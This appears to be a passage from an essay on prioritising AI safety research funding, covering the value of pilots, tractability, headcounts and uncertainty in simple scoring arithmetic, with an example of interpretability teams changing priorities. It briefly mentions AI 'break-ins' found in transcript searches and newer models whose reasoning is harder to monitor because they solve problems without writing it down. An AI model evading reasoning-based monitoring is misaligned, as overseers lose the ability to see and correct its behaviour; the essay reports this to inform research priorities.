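Delay also reduces the value of a pilot. If waiting for the pilot meant that either programme prevented 20% less harm, even a perfect pilot would leave her with 6 units on average, no better than choosing without one. This is a serious concern because AI is progressing fast, and a two-year study of a current model may finish after people have stopped using it.

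The value of information depends on what the answer could have been. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts was worthwhile even though it found no new serious incidents. A dozen more break-ins would have suggested a much larger problem than one partner's faulty tests, and would probably have changed what the company worked on.

A weakness of this calculation is that the funder must already have some idea of the possible results and their chances. If A could also do harm, or prevent 100 units, the value of the pilot would be quite different. But she can often tell whether information would matter without exact numbers. For example, if A were better than B in every plausible case, she could skip the pilot.

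### A team that changed its priorities

Research teams also learn how tractable a problem is by working on it. Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team had tried to break a model down into understandable parts and describe how they interact. It now puts more effort into work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

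Tractability was a large part of the reason. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into ordinary text was working fairly well. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, though Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

The need had also become more urgent. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this works less well if the model can solve a problem without writing much down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team also had real incidents to investigate, including the ones in the UK test, and wanted to know what the models had been "thinking" during them.

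Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it chose by comparative advantage, with experiments to measure progress. Two leading teams reached much the same conclusion after years of work, which is better evidence about tractability than a count of papers. The teams probably follow each other's research closely, so their conclusions aren't fully independent.

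Other researchers shouldn't automatically follow teams that leave a topic. When people leave, the marginal value of those who stay goes up if the topic is still as tractable as before. Suppose half of the researchers leave reverse engineering because it turns out to be a third as tractable as everyone thought. In the logarithmic model, adding one more researcher is then worth two thirds of what it seemed to be worth before, so the departures only partly offset the drop in tractability. If the teams left mainly because a company needs results within 18 months, tractability may hardly have changed, and a university group with ten years could have a good opportunity.

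Counting papers would give nearly the opposite impression. Existing papers on reverse engineering will stay in the databases, and new ones will keep appearing for a while as teams publish work they have already finished. Someone who counted them in early 2027 could easily conclude that the topic was thriving.

### Combining the signals

A funder could put these signals together as follows:

1. List the candidate topics, using several catalogues and asking experts what is missing. A topic that appears in one document gets a place on the list, just like a topic that appears in fifty.
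2. Estimate the harm that each topic addresses, as a range. Use expert estimates, incident rates with severity and exposure, and tests repeated on successive models.
3. Estimate tractability, also as a range. Ask people who have tried the work and people who gave it up, and have them say which step they expect to fail.
4. Count full-time equivalents by what people do rather than by the name of their team.
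5. Calculate the marginal value of one more researcher and drop the topics that do badly under every plausible estimate.
6. For the remaining topics, find the estimate that would change the choice, and pay to improve it if that is cheap and quick enough.

A mention count helps fill the list in the first step and can prompt a check later. If a topic scores highly but hardly anyone mentions it, the funder may have found an opportunity, or missed a field that uses different words for it. If everyone mentions a topic that scores badly, she can trace a few of the claims to their primary sources and see whether those sources contain evidence she has overlooked. But the count shouldn't go into the score. The experts have read the same documents, so their estimates already reflect some of what the count would add.

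Suppose two topics are left at the end. Topic P has an expected harm of 100, a tractability of 0.05 and 150 full-time equivalents, so one more researcher avoids 100 × 0.05/150 = 0.033 units of harm. Topic Q has an expected harm of 40, a tractability of 0.1 and 50 full-time equivalents, so one more researcher avoids 40 × 0.1/50 = 0.08 units. Q looks 2.4 times as good. If the funder had used Q's headcount of 120 instead of its 50 full-time equivalents, the two topics would have tied.

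Many people distrust this kind of arithmetic because it is falsely precise. The staffing figures are rough and the other inputs are mostly guesses, so the result is also a guess. A committee that sees 0.08 next to 0.033 may forget this and treat the question as settled.

This is a good objection to printing the scores without ranges. Suppose the funder is 90% sure that each estimate of harm and tractability is within a factor of three of the truth, and that the errors are independent. Then Q has about a 74% chance of being the better choice. If she is 90% sure only that each estimate is within a factor of ten, the chance falls to about 62%. She should report these probabilities instead of "2.4 times as good", which is a much stronger claim.

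It's a weaker objection to doing the calculation at all. A funder who refuses to write down numbers still has to choose between P and Q, and she will rely on the same guesses about harm and tractability without being able to check them. Once the numbers are on paper, a colleague can point out that the headcount is wrong or that the tractability estimate came from someone who wants the grant. People can still adjust their estimates until their favourite topic wins, so it helps to have different people estimate harm, tractability and staffing, and to collect all the estimates before anyone sees a score. At 62%, though, no scoring method will help much, and the funder would do better to split the money or pay for a quick pilot.
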